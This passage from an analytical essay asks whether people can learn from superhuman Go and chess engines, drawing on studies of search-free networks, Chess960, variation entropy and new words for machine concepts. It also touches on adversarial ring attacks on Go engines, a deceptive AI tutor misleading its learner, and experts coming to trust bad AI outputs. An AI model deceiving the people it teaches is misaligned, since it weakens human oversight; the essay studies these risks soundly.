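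As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a defence that withstands newly trained attackers. KataGo's training has continued since the tests of May 2024, so its current networks may resist the attacks used then, but new attacks are harder to resist. Shin's two wins don't show whether the weakness remains, because he won by holding on to his lead in territory, and reports of the match mention no attack on a ring.

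### When players trust a wrong verdict

A player who reviews a game with KataGo could learn the wrong lesson from a ring position. If the player spends a move saving a ring that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, the engine will rate the move as wasted and may show a large win-rate loss. The player may leave a similar ring undefended next time. A researcher who used KataGo to grade the game would likewise record a good move as a mistake.

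Consulting another engine may not help, because Wang and colleagues also found the weakness in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and other players have used it against FineArt and Sai.

Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so this weakness can hardly explain why professionals' grades improved after 2016. Mistakes in common openings would matter more. Tseng and colleagues mention that KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from selected positions that it would otherwise rarely reach. This improves its judgement of difficult sequences, including the Flying Dagger that Shin played in the second game. Engines without this training presumably judge some of those positions less accurately, and a professional who memorised their recommendations would have learned their mistakes.

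It isn't known how often professionals have adopted engines' mistakes. Researchers could look for opening moves that an early engine recommended and a later one rejects, then check whether professionals took them up in between. A player who doubts an engine's evaluation can test it by trying moves that might refute it. Letting the engine play both sides isn't enough, because an engine that evaluates a group as safe is unlikely to search for the moves that capture it.

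## Whether an incomprehensible move can become comprehensible

There is a simple argument that people can come to understand at least some of the moves that baffle them:

1. Part of an engine's strength is knowledge that applies to many positions, as opposed to calculation that applies to one.
2. People can hold some of that knowledge in their heads, as a rule, a pattern or a feel for the position.
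3. Practice with feedback teaches it to them.

The conclusion is modest, since it leaves open how much people can learn, which moves they will understand and how long that will take. The early 3-3 invasion in Go already shows that the conclusion holds for at least one move.

### How well engines play without search

To separate knowledge from calculation, researchers can switch off an engine's search and see how well the neural network plays alone. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did this in a chess tournament between programs. These Elo ratings compare the programs only with one another:

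| | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search (400 playouts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

A value network without search evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leads to the best one. By the Elo formula, Leela's value network alone would score only about 7% against Leela with a small search of 400 playouts, but about 43% against AlphaZero with search. A better network can therefore make up for a lot of missing calculation.

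Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network with 270 million parameters on 15.3 billion moves that Stockfish had graded. Without search, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, nearly as many as AlphaZero with search. Only about 1% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it could not have memorised most of the answers.

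Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that it usually lost because of a single tactical blunder, which a search would probably have caught. Its rating against people also benefited because the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when several seemed to win easily. Without this help, the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game.

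AlphaGo depended on search too. In November 2026, Dean reported results for its policy network without search. Trained on human games, the network won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older program that rarely beat the strongest human players. After further training by self-play, it won 85%. Dean concluded that pattern recognition alone does not produce superhuman play.

However, engines train their networks on the results of their searches, so a network can learn to suggest moves that once required search. That is how a recent KataGo network can suggest move 37 without the search that AlphaGo needed.

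### Knowledge that depends on familiar positions

Knowledge that applies to many positions may still fail in unfamiliar ones. Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, is a good test of this. When Ruoss and colleagues tried it with their smallest network, which has 9 million parameters, the network's rating against other programs fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539. Lomasov and colleagues say the network with 270 million parameters had such a drop, but Ruoss and colleagues did not test that one on Chess960.

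Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the larger size to imitate Stockfish's choices and entered it in tournaments against Stockfish at its five weakest settings. The network finished third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, a drop of about 240 Elo points relative to its opponents. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in each Chess960 game, so the network was weaker well beyond the opening.

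On Lichess, however, the same network had a rating of 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that its human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so they too play worse in Chess960. Stockfish searches the same way in both games. The comparison is rough because the researchers couldn't choose who played the network on Lichess, and ratings for the two games come from different pools of players.

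Both Chess960 results come from networks that learned from Stockfish's choices in positions from human games. An engine trained by self-play might generalise better or worse. The results suggest that a network's knowledge can be broad enough for nearly every ordinary game and still depend on the usual arrangement of the pieces. This limit matters little to a grandmaster, who mostly plays ordinary chess, but more to anyone who hopes to extract general principles of strategy from an engine.

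### What fits in a person's head

Some moves are right only because of a long, exact sequence. Computers have solved chess endgames with up to seven pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. A player can replay such a win and confirm that every move works, but this won't help in the next endgame unless the moves share a pattern that can be summed up briefly.

Most engine moves are less extreme. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, proposes a measure of how hard an engine's best line is for a person to find. At each step, he takes the gap Δ between the engine's evaluations of its best and second-best moves, in hundredths of a pawn. The chance that a player finds the best move is then

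p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ is about 10 for an expert, 50 for an intermediate player and 100 for a beginner. The "variation entropy" is the sum of −log₂ p over the next eight moves, four by each side. Each additional bit halves the chance of finding the whole line, so 4 bits means a chance of 1 in 16.

Suppose the best move is half a pawn better than the alternative at every step of a line. An expert finds each move 99.3% of the time and the whole line 95% of the time. A beginner finds each move 62% of the time and the whole line about 2% of the time, a surprisal of 5.5 bits.

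Barthelemy applied the measure to about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Chess Championship. In about 64% of them, the engine put either side ahead by less than a pawn. Experts faced lines above 4 bits most often in these balanced positions, while weaker players faced them almost everywhere. He concludes that an engine's evaluation is often of little practical use to a person who can't find the moves it depends on.

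The measure probably exaggerates the difficulty of balanced positions. When two moves are equally good, Δ is zero and p is ½, so the formula gives the choice the maximum difficulty, even though the player loses nothing by choosing either move. Multiplying the chance of a wrong choice by Δ, the loss it causes, would avoid this. Barthelemy also interprets entropy as a load on working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, but he did not test any players.

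In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 games between top engines. They represented each position as a network of pieces and squares, linking each piece to whatever it attacks, defends or controls. They measured tension by the network's largest eigenvalue, as in the later study of Go.

Tension peaked higher in the grandmasters' games but lasted longer in the engines' games. The study attributes the human peak to memorised openings that lead to crowded, complicated positions. Once players have to rely on their own judgement, they exchange pieces and simplify. The study suggests working memory, attention and psychological pressure as possible reasons, but its data contain only moves. Players also simplify because they are ahead or happy with a draw.

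Total tension in human games rose steadily with the players' ratings and was highest in games with long time limits. People can therefore handle more complexity when they have more time. A player studying at home has far more time than in any game, and can also move the pieces, take moves back and check each alternative with an engine. Working memory limits what people can work out during a game much more than what they can follow afterwards.

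To use an idea in a game, though, a player has to reduce it to something short. AlphaZero's bishop move that provokes Black to push a pawn to h6 depends on a line with a queen sacrifice, but the short lesson is that the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more vulnerable. Nobody has found a similarly short lesson in move 37.

The second premise therefore holds for moves whose long justification has a short summary, and nobody knows what share of engine moves that is. Researchers could estimate it by applying Press and Golubev's rule test to strong players' explanations of a random sample of engine moves. The sample needs to be random because players mostly write about moves that someone has found an explanation for.

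### Feedback in games and elsewhere

Games are unusually favourable to the third premise. The rules settle who won, and a game takes hours at most. A player can return to any position, try another move and see an engine's reply within seconds. This feedback makes learning possible, but players still have to make an effort. The clearest improvement among Go professionals is in the opening, where they can memorise moves, and chess-club players learned less when they could reveal the best move at any time.

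The result of a game is certain, but it doesn't establish whether a particular move was good. AlphaGo won the game in which it played move 37, yet today's engines estimate that the move made little difference. Players usually rely on an engine to judge a single move, and engines misjudge some positions. In games, a sceptic can at least check further by playing on from the position as many times as necessary.

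*When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) treats professional chess as a model of how superhuman AI may redistribute authority in fields such as medicine and law. Learning from an AI's recommendations is much harder in those fields than in chess. A doctor can't treat the same patient again from the same starting point with a different drug, and the outcome of a treatment may take years to appear. If doctors follow a recommendation they don't understand, they may have to wait for a large trial to learn whether it was good. They are therefore likely to learn more slowly from AI than chess players have.

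### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for concepts that only machines have, the set that Schut and colleagues call M−H.

Their main argument is about level of detail. The activations inside AlphaZero describe its concepts exactly, but nobody can think with thousands of numbers. Saying that AlphaZero will give up material for a positional advantage is easy to understand but too vague to explain much about any particular move. Chess players settled on words such as "fork", a move that attacks two pieces at once, because they are specific enough to be informative and general enough to come up often. Players can also combine them with other words.

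A new word would also remind readers that the meaning of what it names is still open. If researchers instead call part of a network "king safety", readers will assume that it matches the human idea.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim use move 37 as an example and write that the general concept behind it "is yet to be understood". Google DeepMind (2026) gives a more satisfying account, in which the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. Both accounts can be true because explaining how the stone became useful in one game doesn't tell a player when to put a stone in a similar place in another.

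One objection to coining new words is that a longer description in existing words can express the same thing. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that long descriptions are too cumbersome for conversation, and ask readers to imagine having no word for "house". This shows that names are convenient, but players could recognise forks before anyone named them. The paper itself says that being able to refer to a concept does not mean understanding it. Go players also learned the early 3-3 invasion by combining old terms such as "base" and "corner" rather than coining a new one.

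Another objection is that larger models may come to share human concepts without any special effort. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim instead expect the concepts to diverge once machines become much better than people, because the machines will then do things that people don't know how to do.

Their experiments add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. One such word stands for the model's own idea of a good answer. When the researchers asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, the model rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the reverse. In the published example of the reverse, the model refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, which fits the low ratings it often gave to refusals. The new word thus helped to reveal a little about what the model values.

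### A word that only machines understand

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models what their new words meant. They trained one word to make Google's model Gemma answer in a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of that word, its suggestions included "lack".

The researchers tried the suggestion even though it looked like a mistake. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini, another Google model, the same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms because they affect models consistently but make little sense to people.

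They tested seven simple concepts in the same way, including flattery, refusals and wrong answers. For each one, they measured how far a word or description moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the intended behaviour. On average, the new words covered 92% of that distance, the model's longer descriptions of them covered 83%, and its best single synonym for each covered 39%.

The 83% is encouraging because it shows that ordinary sentences can do most of what a trained word does. But the test measures whether a description works on the model, and "lack" passes even though a person would learn almost nothing from it. A description of a chess concept could likewise steer an engine toward the right plan and be useless to a grandmaster, which only a test with players would reveal.

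### Machines that teach

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* imagines a talking version of AlphaZero and argues that models should actively help people understand them. During a long conversation, the model would track what the learner knows and finds confusing, and choose its explanations accordingly. The learner would gradually come to understand how the model works. The paper recommends starting now, while most models are still cooperative and know little that people don't.

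The most serious objection the paper discusses is that a deceptive model could mislead its student, so for high-stakes decisions the paper favors methods that inspect a model's internals directly. It also suggests that researchers could combine inspection with questioning by altering parts of a model's network while they question it. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers saw.

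A conversation also leaves nothing that other people can examine, unlike a published diagram or rule. The paper suggests that the model write a summary at the end. This would help, but a model that has misled the learner could repeat the error there, so someone would have to check the summary against other evidence.

Evaluation is also difficult because each learner's answers change the lesson, so no two lessons are alike. The paper proposes using language models in place of learners where appropriate. Like the student networks in the grandmaster study, these models may not learn as people do.

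A further risk is that a tutor that adapts to its student's satisfaction may become better at sounding convincing without teaching more. Das and Chernova's experiment already showed how much chess beginners can overestimate what they have learned.

### Deciding before anyone understands

Understanding an AI's output later is of limited use to someone who has to decide today whether to act on it. The delay can be long even in games. Li Zhe explained the early 3-3 invasion about four months after AlphaGo's online games, and move 37 still has no usable explanation after ten years.

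Studying an engine's past moves can help players understand new ones that resemble them. A professional who is familiar with fifth-line shoulder hits is less likely to dismiss the next one as an error. But this experience helps least with the moves that differ most from anything players have seen before, which are also the hardest to judge.

Players also had good reason to study AlphaGo's moves, because it won. Viewers could not judge which moves deserved hours of study by surprise alone, since some of AlphaGo's strange moves were errors. In Go, players mostly came to understand the engine's moves after they had evidence that it was strong, so their understanding could not have provided that evidence.

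A mathematician can accept a proof after checking it and look for the idea behind it later, but a Go player who accepts an unexplained move has to trust the engine. A commenter on *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, a 2026 essay by the Go teacher Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, observes that checking a proof is usually trivial compared with constructing it, and that a person who has checked one may still be unable to construct a similar proof. The commenter considers Go engines worse in this respect because they give an answer without a proof.

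### When a bad output comes to look sensible

Vazquez Nuñez argues that people who consult an engine don't realize that they have failed to understand it. The essay draws on experience at an online Go school that opened during the pandemic. By Vazquez Nuñez's estimate, about half of the students used an engine in at least one game, and one in ten did so habitually, although the games were unrated and had no prizes. Students who admitted using an engine still felt that they were in control and thinking for themselves.

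The essay describes a similar effect on people who investigate cheating. They usually check a suspicious game with their own engine, see its recommendation and conclude that the move was the "natural" one to play. Once they have seen the answer, they can no longer judge how hard it would have been to find, so they underestimate how likely it is that the player had help.

Vazquez Nuñez draws the broad lesson that people underestimate how willingly they will hand over their culture, economy and autonomy to AI, even when they have no financial reason to. Vazquez Nuñez also says the essay relies on anecdotes and is not meant as rigorous proof. In the comments, a reader who works with AI research tools describes a similar pattern in which people believe they have investigated a hypothesis thoroughly without ever having looked at the data or the code themselves.

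In these Go examples, the engine's moves were mostly good, so people who misjudged how well they understood a move were still usually right to think it was good. The danger is greater for someone overseeing an AI if bad outputs also come to look natural, much as Deep Blue's random move came to look deep to Kasparov's team.

How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a system's baffling outputs are good, and that 90% of the good ones make sense to an expert after some study. If b is the share of bad outputs that also come to make sense, the chance that an output is good once it makes sense is

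(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × b)

If b is 10%, the chance rises from 80% to 97%, so studying the output was well worth the effort. If b is 60%, the chance rises only to 86%. If b is 90%, it stays at 80%, and studying the output has only made the expert more confident.

Researchers could measure how often strong Go or chess players find reasons for losing moves. They would mix an engine's best moves with plausible moves that lose, and let the players study each position without an engine before judging the move. They would tell a randomly chosen half of the players that every move came from a superhuman engine, and tell the other half nothing about the source. If the first group found reasons for more of the losing moves, the engine's reputation would be making bad moves look sensible.
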